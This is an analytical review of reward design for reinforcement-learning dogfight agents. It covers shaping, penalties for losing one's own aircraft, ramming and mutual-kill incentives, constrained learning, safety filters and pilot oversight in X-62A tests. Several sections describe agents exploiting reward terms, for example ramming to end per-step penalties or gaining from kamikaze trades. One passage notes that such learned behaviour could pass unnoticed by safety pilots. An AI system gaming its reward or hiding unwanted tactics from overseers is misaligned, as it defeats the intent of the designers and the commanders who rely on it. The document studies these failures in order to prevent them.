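Rising total reward, the usual check on a shaped agent, can be misleading. *Enhancing Adversarial Policy Learning via Value-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) compares total reward with wins. Two agents move around a flat arena, 15 by 15 metres, with two obstacles. The first to get the other within 5 metres, inside its firing angle and in clear view, wins. If both do so at the same moment, or neither does before time runs out, the fight is a draw.

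All versions of the agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and fought the same fixed opponent. The basic reward combined the result of the fight with dense terms for angle and distance. The researchers trained each version ten times from different random starts and tested it in 200 fights after every 50 training episodes. The table shows the win rates near the end of training.

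| Reward | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 71.4 | 67.9–74.9 |
| With a bonus for unfamiliar states | 75.7 | 72.5–78.9 |
| With potential-based shaping | 79.1 | 76.6–81.6 |
| With value-based shaping | 88.6 | 86.6–90.6 |

The potential-based version set the final potential to zero, as Grześ requires. In theory, this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the improvement must come from easier learning. But this guarantee applies only to the reward to which the designer adds the potential. Here that reward already contained dense terms, and if they favoured the wrong behaviour, the shaping did not correct them.

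Value-based shaping gives up the guarantee on purpose. At each step the agent receives

$$\tilde r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is its current estimate of the total future reward from state $s$. The weight $\beta$ starts at zero and rises towards 0.05 as the estimate improves. Fixing it at 0.05 from the start gave fewer wins. So did letting it rise to 0.10, a version whose results didn't differ significantly from those with the basic reward.

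The agent that won most often could earn less of the basic reward than the agents it outperformed. Agents that optimised the hand-written terms scored well but won less often. According to the researchers, the value estimate draws the agent to states from which it is likely to win, even if it gives up some immediate points.

There may be a simpler reason. $V$ is an estimate of the same basic reward, dense terms included, so it contains no separate knowledge of what winning requires. But adding it at every step counts later rewards repeatedly. If the estimate is accurate, a reward $n$ steps away has a total weight of

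$$(1 + \beta n)\,\gamma^n$$

instead of $\gamma^n$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward 100 steps away counts six times as much as it otherwise would. Winning and losing come at the end of a fight, while points for good angles come throughout, so the method shifts weight from the guidance to the result. Retraining the basic version with a higher discount factor would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

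The arena is very different from a dogfight between F-16s, and *Enhancing Adversarial Policy Learning via Value-Based Reward Shaping* acknowledges that the results might change against an opponent that adapts. The win rate also doesn't distinguish draws from defeats, and the results don't show how often each version ended a fight with a simultaneous shot, the arena's equivalent of a mutual kill.

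The sparse reward is also imperfect, because luck affects the reward for a kill when weapons hit only with some probability. Suppose a missile fired from a good position hits 70 percent of the time and one from a poor position hits 30 percent of the time. If an agent tries each once, there is a 9 percent chance that the poor shot hits and the good one misses, so the reward favors the worse position. Luck averages out over many fights, so it slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

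A designer could remove this noise by rewarding the agent at launch for the estimated chance of a hit, but that changes what the agent has to do to earn the reward. If the simulator ends the fight when Blue dies, a reward for an actual hit gives Blue a reason to stay alive until its missile arrives. A reward at launch removes that reason, because Blue keeps the points even if it dies while the missile is in the air.

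### Harder tasks instead of extra rewards

Besides causing unintended behaviour, shaping limits the agent's ability to find the best policy, according to DeMay and colleagues, because the developer specifies part of the solution in advance. Head-on attacks, which worked well under the AlphaDogfight rules, are a plausible example. An agent that loses points whenever it is in front of its opponent has little reason to try them. This limit is useful if the designer wants to prevent such attacks, but harmful if the designer has merely assumed that good fighting looks a certain way.

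APL's alternative, which it used for its own agents, was to combine self-play with a curriculum of progressively harder tasks. The learning agent fought opponents drawn from a collection of its earlier versions, usually favoring the stronger ones. When its win ratio reached a set target, a copy joined the collection and the curriculum moved one stage closer to the full fight. The agent could learn from the result of the game because the early stages were easy enough for it to win sometimes.

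The value-based shaping study also used a curriculum, in this case to train the fixed opponent. The opponent practised first against a stationary target, then against one that moved in straight lines, and then for 15 rounds against frozen copies of itself.

A curriculum can change what the agent practises without changing the reward. If the last stage is the real task, the agent finishes by training for the real objective, including any flaws in how that task is scored. Habits from earlier stages may persist, though. For example, Lockheed's agent may have learned to break off early from training with extra health.

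## Penalties for the agent's own loss, and limits outside the reward

Whatever shaping they use, designers must still decide how heavily to penalize the agent for losing its aircraft. In published reward functions, this penalty ranges from zero to several times the smallest reward for a kill. Even a penalty that looks severe may leave the agent with a net positive reward for a mutual kill.

### What a mutual kill earns in five reward functions

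The table compares five published designs. Four appeared in earlier sections under the same names. The fifth comes from *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), a version of the pursuit-lock-launch study mentioned earlier. Its agent has only one missile and has to chase an opponent, lock on and hit it.

| Reward function | Charge for loss or collision | Score for a mutual kill | Reported result |
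|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues | −2 if shot down, −5 for leaving the area | −1 to 0 | 64% wins, 16% losses |
| *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat* | −5 if shot down or crashed | −4 to +5 | 90% wins, 7% losses |
| Li and colleagues | None | 0 for ramming, against 800 for a missile hit | Missile hits in 96.5 to 100% of fights |
| *Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* | −1 within 10 metres of the opponent | −1 for a collision | 73 to 76% wins for three of four self-play agents |
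| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | −300 for the team's defeat, up to −0.3 per step under missile threat | 0 for an even trade followed by a draw | About 90% wins during training |

These results aren't enough to rank the reward functions, because the opponents and rules differ from row to row. They also don't show how often the agents lost their own aircraft while destroying the opponent's, since none of the five studies counts mutual kills separately. Selmonaj and colleagues record a win when no opponent is left and a loss when none of their own aircraft is left. If the last two aircraft destroy each other, the fight meets both definitions. *Coordinated Strategies* has the same overlap.

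### Penalties meant to outweigh a kill

Under the 2-point penalty that Selmonaj and colleagues chose, the value of a head-on exchange depends on the simulated cannon, which has a hit probability of 70 percent in their more agile aircraft type. Suppose a Blue and a Red aircraft of this type enter each other's firing zone at the same moment and both keep shooting until at least one goes down. Both go down in 54 percent of these exchanges, and each survives alone in 23 percent. Blue destroys Red 77 percent of the time and loses its own aircraft equally often, so its expected score is between −0.77 and 0, and an agent that could break away unharmed should do so.

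The penalty didn't eliminate such exchanges. When the team tested its trained agents in three-against-three fights, the few remaining losses came mostly from aircraft that faced each other and fired at the same time. This would be expected if some agents had no safe way out, because an agent that turns away from an opponent already aiming at it can no longer shoot back and is still in danger.

The kill reward formula, as printed, may deter head-on attacks more than its stated range of 1 to 2 suggests. It adds the angle between the opponent's nose and the agent, scaled to run from 0 to 1, to the share of ammunition the agent has used. A head-on kill early in the fight would earn almost nothing, which is below the stated range, and a mutual kill would score close to −2, the same as dying alone. The paper also describes the ammunition term as encouraging efficiency, although the term grows as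 the agent uses up its ammunition.

The upper-level policy, which orders each aircraft to fight or escape, has a weaker deterrent against mutual kills because they score 0. It earns a bonus of 0.1 for ordering an attack on an opponent that is within 5 kilometres and within 15 degrees of the aircraft's nose, whichever way that opponent is pointing. It can earn the corresponding bonus for ordering an escape only when the aircraft's nose is more than 30 degrees off the opponent, so when two aircraft are nose to nose, only an order to attack can earn a bonus. In the best configuration, the bonuses still raised wins from 55.9 to 63.7 percent and cut losses from 20.2 to 16.2 percent, so their benefit elsewhere evidently outweighed any harm they did in head-on positions.

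*Coordinated Strategies*, a later study by members of the same group, moved to three dimensions and raised the penalty for any loss to 5. It also raised the kill reward for the attack policy, which is

$$r_k = 4.5\cos\omega + 5.5$$

According to the paper, this reward increases the more the agent attacks from behind, which is correct if $\omega$ is the adverse angle. In that case, a kill from directly behind earns 10 points and a head-on kill earns 1, so a head-on mutual kill is worth −4.

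But the paper defines the symbol in the formula as the antenna train angle. If this is the usual track angle, the formula no longer favors attacks from behind. The cannon's zone spans only 8 degrees, so the agent's nose must be almost on the target for any kill. Every kill, even a head-on one, would therefore earn more than 9.9 points, and a mutual kill would score almost +5.

The difference is large because mutual kills should be common with this cannon, which has an 80 percent chance per step of destroying an aircraft in its zone. If two aircraft start hitting each other at the same step, both go down in two thirds of cases. Blue's expected score for the exchange is −3.3 on the first reading and +4.2 on the second. The second reading would create a strong kamikaze incentive, even though the penalty is five times the smallest kill reward.

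The results don't show which version the team trained. In single combat, the F-16 attack policy from the last training stage won 64 percent of fights against the previous stage's policy, lost 15 percent and drew the rest. An agent could win that often by getting behind its opponents or by shooting first from the front.

### Ramming, collisions and even trades

The opponents that Li and colleagues used fly straight, weave or circle, and never shoot, so ramming is the only way for both aircraft to go down together. The agents learned to bring the opponent down both with missiles and by ramming, although only a missile hit earns the final reward.

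At every step, the reward subtracts one amount that grows with the distance to the opponent and another that grows with the aiming error. Ramming ends the fight and stops these penalties, so a score of zero for ramming still gives the agent an incentive to do it.

The results can be used to estimate how many points this saves. Against the circling opponent, the best version hit with its missile in 96.5 percent of fights, which earned it about 770 points per fight on average. But its average total was −1,187, so the penalties must have taken away nearly 2,000 points per fight. A fight lasts at most 1,900 steps, so the penalties averaged at least one point per step.

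At the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that loses one point per step would score higher by ramming at once than by waiting more than about 220 steps for a guaranteed missile hit. Few agents still in training can count on a hit, because they must first hold a lock for five seconds. Removing the incentive to ram would take a penalty of about 100 points, the discounted total of the per-step penalties that ramming avoids. The published success rates cover only missile hits, so they don't show how often agents rammed after training.

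A direct penalty for collisions avoids part of this problem. In *Noisy Air Combat*, the penalty applies to both aircraft, so it can deter collisions even between equal opponents. An aircraft in that study is in a firing position only when it is behind its opponent, so two aircraft that face each other score 0 and can't shoot each other down.

The environment adds random errors of several metres to the enemy's observed position, so an agent can't tell exactly when it is about to cross the 10-metre line and has to keep a margin. Four self-play agents each fought 1,000 times against an agent trained without self-play. The best won 758 fights, lost 109 and tied 133. Wins, losses and ties add up to 1,000 for every agent, so any collisions were either counted as one of these or didn't end the fight.

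*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has no separate penalty for losing an aircraft. Each side has two aircraft, and if the fight reaches the 15-minute limit, the side with more survivors wins. If each side has lost one aircraft by then, the fight is a draw worth 0, the same as if nobody had fired. If the two remaining aircraft destroy each other, the rules don't determine a result, because each side has eliminated the other.

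An aircraft's survival still has some value under this reward, because only a living aircraft can earn up to 0.4 points per step for pointing at a nearby enemy. The penalty for an approaching missile also comes before the aircraft is lost, which makes it easier for the agent to learn what it should have done. In one illustrated fight, the trained agents first evaded the incoming missiles, then turned back towards the enemy and fired at closer range. This suggests that penalising agents for approaching missiles can teach self-preservation even where the final score ignores individual losses, though a single example is weak evidence.

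### When the agent avoids the fight

If the penalty is too high, the agent scores highest by staying away from the enemy. In the earlier invented example, the patient tactic scores $0.55K - 0.2D$. If the agent can flee without risk and fleeing scores 0, fleeing is the better choice once $D$ exceeds $2.75K$.

The safe range for $D$ depends on how well the agent can fight. The table compares the original example with the earlier variation in which Red was very hard to catch.

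| | Head-on is best | Patient is best | Fleeing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $D < 0.625K$ | $0.625K < D < 2.75K$ | $D > 2.75K$ |
| Red is harder to catch | $D < 1.33K$ | Never | $D > 1.33K$ |

Against the stronger opponent, no value of $D$ makes the patient tactic the best choice. As the designer raises $D$, the agent switches directly from attacking head-on to running away. The same happens with an unskilled agent. The designer has to make the patient tactic work better, perhaps with easier opponents or shaping for position, before any value of $D$ can make the agent choose it.

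Selmonaj and colleagues found that adding a second penalty for friendly fire made their agents slightly too cautious. Their basic reward already subtracted 2 from an agent that shot down a teammate, and the new version also subtracted 2 from the victim. Friendly fire became rarer, but so did other kinds of kills and losses, and draws increased notably. The team concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better combat performance.

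They also saw agents flee when the fighting policy was in control. For example, some agents left the permitted area when their team far outnumbered its opponents. The authors suspect too little training in such lopsided fights. The reward may have contributed, because only the aircraft that makes the kill receives it. If five aircraft chase one, each has a small chance of earning the reward but still risks the penalty. That could explain why an agent would hang back, but not why it would leave the area and lose 5 points, so insufficient training better explains why some agents left.

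Ordering fewer attacks doesn't necessarily reduce an agent's losses. Selmonaj and colleagues tested 16 versions of the upper-level policy, in eight pairs that differed only in whether the policy could choose its target. In every pair, the version that could choose ordered more attacks, won more often, and drew and lost less often. In the pair with the largest difference, it ordered attacks 93.7 percent of the time instead of 72.3 and lost 16.9 percent of fights instead of 17.4. Choosing a target is an advantage in itself, so the comparison doesn't prove that attacking more reduces losses, but it also doesn't support the idea that ordering more escapes reduces them.

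Draws alone are poor evidence of avoidance, since they depend on the time limit. In the same study, most ten-against-ten and fifteen-against-fifteen fights ended in draws, even with the time limit doubled. With so many aircraft, at least one on each side is likely to survive. *Coordinated Strategies* allowed test fights to run ten times as long as training fights, because larger fights otherwise mostly ended in draws. With the longer limit, only 6 percent of ten-against-ten fights ended that way. Its upper-level policy became slightly more cautious as teams grew, choosing the defensive policy 7 percent of the time instead of 4.

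A scoring rule can also encourage avoidance without a large penalty. Under the rules of *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a team that is ahead by two aircraft to one wins if it survives until time runs out, so it has a reason to stay out of missile range in an area 200 kilometres long. The paper doesn't report that its agents did this.

Some agents fail to attack because they have never discovered how. Two of the standard algorithms that Li and colleagues tested never hit the straight-flying opponent with a missile, although they learned to follow it closely. The penalty for a launch is only 6 points, compared with a reward of 800 for a hit. But until an agent has learned to hold a lock, its launches bring only the penalty, so it learns early on not to fire. Lowering the penalty for its own loss wouldn't help such an agent, but demonstrations helped. The best version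 also learned from 20 successful fights flown by a rule-based program, and it hit the same opponent every time.

Rewarding an agent for running away can shorten its survival. Selmonaj and colleagues trained their escape policy with penalties only, then tried adding 0.1 points for each step spent more than 13 kilometres from the opponents and subtracting 0.1 for each step within 6 kilometres. Agents with these extra terms survived for less time. A version that required high speed for the bonus did worse in tests, because faster aircraft left the permitted area more often.

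According to the paper, an agent can collect enough points to keep its total positive even after being shot down. Twenty steps at a safe distance do earn enough to offset the penalty for a loss. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the agent keeps those points whether or not it dies next, and staying alive would earn it more. The penalty for being close may have done more harm. At the study's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that expects to remain within 6 kilometres loses up to 2 points by carrying on, the same as the penalty for being shot down.

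The defensive policy in *Coordinated Strategies* avoids both difficulties. Its reward is the change in distance, divided by the size of the map. An agent can gain only about 1 point this way, however long the fight lasts, and it loses 5 if it is shot down.

### What an uncrewed aircraft should cost

A designer can't set $D$ just from knowing that an uncrewed aircraft is cheap and carries no pilot. Suppose a drone costs a tenth as much to replace as the fighter it attacks, and the designer uses these prices as the rewards, so that $D = 0.1K$. In the original example, the head-on tactic then scores $0.74K$ and the patient one $0.53K$. A force that cares only about replacement prices should want its drones to attack head-on and accept many mutual kills.

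Replacement prices don't include the value of what the aircraft would have done next. If a surviving drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying another enemy on the same flight, that adds $0.5K$ to the loss, for a total of $0.6K$, and the two tactics are almost equal. If the drone also protects a crewed aircraft, or if the factory needs months to deliver another, the patient tactic is better. For a drone without enough fuel to return, $D$ may be close to zero even if the aircraft was expensive.

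The value of the target also varies. Only the ratio of $D$ to $K$ affects which tactic scores higher, so a cheap drone attacking another cheap drone may need the same caution as a fighter attacking another fighter. If the target might be a decoy, the expected value of a kill falls and the ratio rises.

A simulator can estimate how often each tactic destroys the enemy and how often it loses the aircraft, but not what those outcomes are worth, which depends on the mission, the remaining stock of aircraft and how much risk the force will accept. A commander should decide how heavily to penalize a loss, and some may reasonably choose a penalty that makes trading aircraft worthwhile. The designer should ask for that penalty before training instead of choosing whichever value gives the most wins.

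Win rates can't replace this decision, because they already include a judgement about losses. Selmonaj and colleagues preferred the reward that allowed more friendly fire, and so accepted more losses of their own aircraft in return for fewer draws. That may be sensible for a team of expendable drones, but few commanders would choose a reward by win rate alone if the team included crewed aircraft.

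The appropriate penalty for losing an aircraft can also change after training. An air force may accept losing an aircraft to destroy one at the start of a conflict, but have few aircraft left a month later. Changing the penalty in the reward function does not affect a policy that has finished training. The force would need to retrain the policy, or to train it from the beginning with the current penalty as one of its inputs.

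### Limits that extra kills cannot buy off

When a rule is enforced by a penalty inside the reward, an agent can still score higher by breaking it if the gain exceeds the penalty. Li and colleagues subtract 4 points for every step the agent spends below 2,000 metres or above 7,000. An agent that could hit its opponent only by spending 50 steps below 2,000 metres would lose 200 points but gain 800 for the hit. This is acceptable for some rules, but no number of simulated kills should make up for violating others, such as the minimum distance to an aircraft with a person in it.

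Constrained learning separates the rule from the reward. The designer sets a limit on how often something may happen, and training looks for the highest reward within that limit:

$$\text{maximise } K \cdot P(\text{enemy destroyed}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{self destroyed}) \le \ell$$

A common method subtracts $\lambda \cdot P(\text{self destroyed})$ from the objective and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the agent loses its aircraft more often than the limit allows and falls, though never below zero, when losses are less frequent. It works like the penalty $D$, except that training sets its value.

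The original example shows what different limits would produce if an agent could mix its tactics from fight to fight.

| Limit on own losses | Best mixture | Enemy destroyed | Final $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Always head-on | 80% | 0 |
| 30% | Head-on in a quarter of fights, patient in the rest | 61% | $0.625K$ |
| 20% | Always patient | 55% | $0.625K$ to $2.75K$ |
| 10% | Patient in half of fights, fleeing in the rest | 27.5% | $2.75K$ |

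With a limit set outside the reward, such as Lu and Chen's limit on crashes, the designer no longer has to guess which penalty produces an acceptable loss rate. But someone still has to choose the limit, and a strict one can make the agent avoid fights, as the last row shows.

The limit also applies only to the average over the fights used in training. An agent that meets a 10 percent limit can still lose one aircraft in ten, and may lose far more against an opponent absent from training. Constrained learning therefore suits a loss rate that a commander has accepted in advance, but it isn't enough to enforce a rule that the aircraft must obey on every flight.

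For such rules, engineers can put a filter between the policy and the aircraft's controls. At every step, the filter predicts where the requested control input would lead. It passes the input on if the aircraft could still recover safely afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with a recovery manoeuvre. The reward plays no part in this decision, so the policy can't get an unsafe input through by accepting a penalty.

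An altitude filter has to account for dive angle as well as altitude. Suppose an aircraft dives at 700 feet per second and can pull out at 5 g. If it holds its speed, it loses roughly 1,100 feet while levelling out from a 45-degree dive, but only about 60 feet from a 10-degree dive. To keep the aircraft above a hard deck at 1,000 feet, the filter must act by about 2,100 feet in the steep dive and 1,060 feet in the shallow one. Lockheed Martin's altitude penalty in the AlphaDogfight Trials depended on height alone and was still negligible at 1,400 feet, where an aircraft in the steep dive would already be too low to stay above the hard deck.

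A separation filter can make some tactics impossible. Suppose two aircraft close head-on at 1,500 feet per second and must stay at least 500 feet apart, the minimum in the Air Force's training rules. If Blue turns away at 5 g and Red flies straight on, Blue needs about two and a half seconds to move 500 feet to the side, so the filter must act when the aircraft are about 3,750 feet apart. The simulated gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials reached only 3,000 feet, so this filter would have prevented any head-on gun attack. If both aircraft reliably turned away from each other, each would have to move only 250 feet, and the filter could wait until they were about 2,700 feet apart.

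These estimates leave out sensor errors, the time an aircraft needs to roll into a turn, and an opponent that turns the same way, so a real filter needs larger margins. A filter can keep Blue above a certain altitude, but it can't guarantee that Blue will survive the fight, because it controls only Blue and can't stop Red from shooting.

The designer must also decide whether to train with the filter switched on. A policy trained without it may depend on manoeuvres that the filter blocks, while one trained with it may learn to dive carelessly because the filter will pull the aircraft out. A small penalty each time the filter intervenes can discourage such dives. Opponents may also exploit the filter, for instance by leading the agent down towards the hard deck, where a forced recovery would spoil its aim.

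A safety pilot provides a further limit and can notice dangers that the engineers didn't write into the filter, but needs time to react. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, the aircraft get 1,500 feet closer during a one-second delay, which is three times the 500-foot minimum. The altitude and separation rules therefore have to leave enough room for the pilot to take over in a head-on approach.

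### What the test flights used

AI agents moved from simulated dogfights to real ones in 2023, when they flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, against crewed F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that the flights began with defensive manoeuvres to establish flight safety. The teams moved on to nose-to-nose attacks only after that, and the aircraft then came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

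If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were a little over a second apart. They still stayed much farther apart than the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the winner sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. Under the damage formula of those trials, an attack that stops at 2,000 feet does only 16 percent of the damage of a full head-on pass, so an agent that relied on the last few hundred feet would have lost most of its advantage.

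Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the programme made only 21 test flights in total and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. Even if every flight had been a dogfight with the same agent, 21 flights without an intervention would be consistent with a true intervention rate of up to 13 percent per flight.

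Later tests examined rules that the aircraft's computer applies to an agent from outside. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes two programmes run side by side at Edwards Air Force Base. In the first, an agent used live infrared sensor data to fly 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet over eight flights in April 2026. In the second, called HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers installed another developer's agent in the X-62's mission computer and evaluated safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

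When the agent comes from another developer, this arrangement lets the operator enforce a limit without seeing the reward function or retraining the policy. Ryan doesn't list the rules, say how often they took effect, or report whether the agent had trained with them, so it is unclear whether they changed the agent's tactics.

The Air Force has since extended AI control to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one of the jets converted under the VENOM programme. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The conversion leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. The announcement describes tests of autonomous flight, not a dogfight, so it provides no evidence of how the agent balances a kill against its own loss.

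The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown its own agents in the Gripen E fighter. According to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, an agent controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Saab trains its agents for millions of simulated flight hours against "defined objectives" and says it builds safety and control into development from the start. Halldale's report doesn't identify the objectives, the limits on the agent or the role of any pilot aboard.

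None of these accounts gives a reward function. They don't give a penalty for the agent's own loss or a score for a mutual kill, or specify whether the agents trained under a fixed penalty or a constraint. The developers may have good reasons to keep these details secret, since an enemy who knew how an agent valued its own aircraft could exploit that knowledge. But an outsider can't tell whether an agent kept its distance because it learned to in training or because a rule, a filter or the test plan required it.

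The reward will matter more as the tests move to longer ranges. DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft to test several agents at once, and the programme's new manager describes its goal as combat beyond visual range with multiple aircraft. With simulated missiles, an agent could sacrifice its own aircraft to destroy an opponent's in every engagement while the real aircraft stayed miles apart. This would break no altitude or separation rule and give a safety pilot watching for physical danger no reason to take over. Evaluators could detect what the agent had learned only by counting simulated mutual kills or examining the reward function.

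## Combining aggressive and cautious policies

How much caution an agent needs changes during a fight. When neither aircraft has an advantage, Blue usually does best to maneuver behind Red. But if Red crosses in front of Blue at 1,500 feet with its nose pointing elsewhere, Blue should shoot at once, even from the side. Blue has little reason to take that shot if its reward is mostly for position, or to get behind Red if the reward is mostly for aim.

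A single policy could in principle learn both aggressive and cautious behavior, since it observes the situation at every step, but the weights of its shaping terms usually stay fixed throughout the fight. Lockheed Martin's team divided the work among several policies so that it didn't have to settle on one set of weights.

### Three frozen policies and a selector

Pope and colleagues trained PHANG-MAN's control-zone policy, aggressive shooter and conservative shooter separately. They then froze these three flying policies and trained the upper layer, which they call the policy selector. If they had kept training the flying policies, the selector would have had to learn the value of options whose behavior kept changing. Freezing also let the team replace one flying policy without retraining the other two.

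Each of PHANG-MAN's three lower policies can fight from start to finish, whereas in many hierarchical designs each lower policy handles only part of the task. PHANG-MAN's selector therefore chooses a style of fighting. Ten times a second, it scores the three policies, and the highest-scoring one supplies the next five control inputs. In one fight against the conservative shooter, the agent started in the better position, overshot its opponent after about 500 steps, recovered, and won with a long run of hits.

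The selector gains 5 points for each step that Blue has Red in its sights and loses 5 for each step that Red has Blue in its sights. It also receives smaller penalties for low altitude and poor aim. The aim penalty guides learning while hits are still rare.

The selector used the three policies in different proportions against different opponents. For instance, its choices against a copy of the whole agent differed clearly from its choices against Randy, an opponent that manoeuvred at random. Pope and colleagues (2021) report that the selector did at least as well as the best single policy against each opponent, and much better than any single policy across several opponents.

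### Fewer wins, but no more losses

The team tested each version of the agent in 300 fights, 100 each against the first version of PHANG-MAN, the conservative shooter and the aggressive shooter. The table shows the combined results for the version sent to the final (9b) and the three that followed. The last column counts the remaining fights, presumably mostly draws.

| Version | Terms in the selector's reward | Training of control-zone policy | Wins | Losses | Remainder |
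|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9b | Hits given and received, aim, altitude | 3 weeks | 191 | 57 | 52 |
| 10 | Hits given and received | 4 weeks | 150 | 59 | 91 |
| 11a | Hits given and received, aim, altitude | 4 weeks | 179 | 60 | 61 |
| 11b | Hits given and received, aim, altitude | 4 weeks | 184 | 58 | 58 |

Version 10 won 41 fewer fights than 9b but lost only two more. Without the aim and altitude terms, the agent was worse at finishing fights but not noticeably more reckless. Against the conservative shooter, which evades persistently, its wins fell from 62 to 38, more than half of the total drop, while its losses stayed at 26. This would be expected if the selector had trouble learning to point the aircraft's nose at an opponent that keeps evading.

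The altitude term in the selector's reward seems to have made little difference. Version 10, which lacked the term, and version 11b, which had it, each went below the hard deck three times in 300 fights. All three flying policies have their own altitude penalties, so the aircraft had some protection regardless of the selector's reward.

The gap of 41 wins is more than three times its standard error, so chance in the test fights is unlikely to explain it. Differences in training are harder to rule out, because each version appears to come from a single training run and version 10 used a control-zone policy with an extra week of training. Versions 11a and 11b used the same four-week policy but won 179 and 184 fights, so the extra week alone can't account for the drop. However, these later versions had a different advantage: 40 percent of their training fights began from the competition's starting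 positions (with some random variation), up from 25 percent.

A difference of one day in training also affected the results. Version 9a, with one day less training than 9b, won 185 fights and lost 69. Version 11b, with one day more than 11a, won five more fights and lost two fewer. The number of wins therefore changed by five or six, far less than 41. The number of losses changed by up to 12, so a small effect of the missing terms on survival could have gone unnoticed. Several runs of each version from different random starts would show whether there was one.

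All three test opponents were closely related to the agent. Two were flying policies that the selector could choose, and the third was an earlier PHANG-MAN. Version 9b won 77 percent of its test fights that had a winner. It also won its semi-final, so it could handle some unfamiliar opponents, but the tests had not shown how it would do against one like Heron's agent. Pope and colleagues call training across a population of agents a promising next step.

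### Heron's league of opponents

Heron had already taken that step by varying the opponents its agent, Falco, trained against, whereas Lockheed built variety into the agent itself. Benjamin Bell told Aviation Week that Falco trained against a league of 102 other agents with different reward structures, ways of controlling the aircraft and neural network designs. In a question session quoted by Tech Monitor, he ranked the training set-up as the second most important thing Heron did differently, after smooth control.

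Opponents trained with different rewards fight in different ways. One rewarded for position will decline a head-on pass, while one rewarded for aim will meet it with accurate fire. An agent that trains only against copies of itself may face only one of these responses.

The league helped to produce Falco's head-on attack. Brett Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron never programmed the tactic. As he understood it, the agents became so good at conventional manoeuvring that their fights often ended in draws. The agents with high win rates were those that opened with a head-on shot, and Heron "picked the winners".

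Ranking agents by wins gives a draw no more credit than a loss. Suppose a careful agent wins 30 fights in 100, loses 10 and draws 60, while a head-on attacker wins 50, loses 40 and ends 10 in mutual kills. The attacker has more wins, but the careful agent leads by 20 to 10 on wins minus losses. Falco lost so rarely that it would probably have come out ahead on either measure. In another league, ranking by wins could easily promote an agent that wins more only by taking risks that also get it killed more often.

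According to Darcey, when Lockheed's agent or the human pilot avoided the head-on pass, Falco could still get behind them by ordinary manoeuvring and shoot from there. It combined aggressive and patient fighting without a separate selector.

### How varied opponents expose a reckless policy

A head-on attack looks safe against opponents that can't aim. Suppose a kill scores 1 and a loss −1, and take these invented average scores:

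| Opponent | Head-on | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Poor aim | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Accurate aim | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Adding a few accurate opponents to a league of poor shots isn't enough to make the patient tactic better, because head-on attacks score higher on average until accurate opponents make up more than 44 percent of the fights. The agent must therefore often face opponents that punish recklessness. An agent that could tell early which kind of opponent it faced would do better than with either tactic alone, but a head-on pass leaves little time for that.

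Some training methods choose opponents according to results. DeMay and colleagues favoured skilled opponents in APL's self-play to keep the agent improving and to prevent overfitting, in which it learns to beat particular opponents instead of learning to fight in general. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method, prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws past opponents from a pool and favours the more challenging ones.

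An air-combat agent can do much worse when its opponent changes. In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, Han, Cheng and Lv (2024) trained an agent to choose among eight standard manoeuvres in a simulated F-16. Its opponent followed a decision tree, and the agent won 85.75 percent of fights. The researchers then switched off some of the opponent's rules. Against four variants without the self-protection rule, which makes an aircraft climb when it is too low and fly straight when it is too slow, the agent won 53 to 57 percent of fights and lost about 31 percent. Against two variants that kept this rule but lacked others, it won about 70 percent and lost about 15 percent.

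So the agent lost twice as often to opponents that took less care to protect themselves. This may be partly because it had learned to dive and then chase opponents as they climbed away from the ground, which doesn't work on an opponent that stays low.

The effect was far larger in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where an agent trained only against a fixed baseline beat that baseline by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 but lost 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained with self-play.

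Self-play can also hide a decline in an agent's performance against opponents outside training. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) studied two agents that learned a competitive game by playing each other. Between episodes 8,000 and 12,000, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5 to 21.6 percent. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent because the two agents were adapting to each other. The paper recommends regular tests against a fixed outside opponent.

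For head-on passes, the most worrying habit is a learned convention about which way to turn. Two copies of an agent might both learn to break right at the last moment and never collide, but either could hit an unfamiliar opponent that breaks left. In drone racing, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that such habits don't carry over. Agents trained together learned to coordinate, but their coordination failed with unfamiliar opponents. To address this, the researchers drew a quarter of the opponents from a league of 20 fixed policies. Four of these had learned only to fly fast laps and ignored other drones, so the learning agent also met opponents that never gave way.

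In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones that had trained only against their opponent's latest version sometimes failed, or even crashed, when an opponent hovered or flew erratically. The paper suggests training against more varied opponents but doesn't test this.

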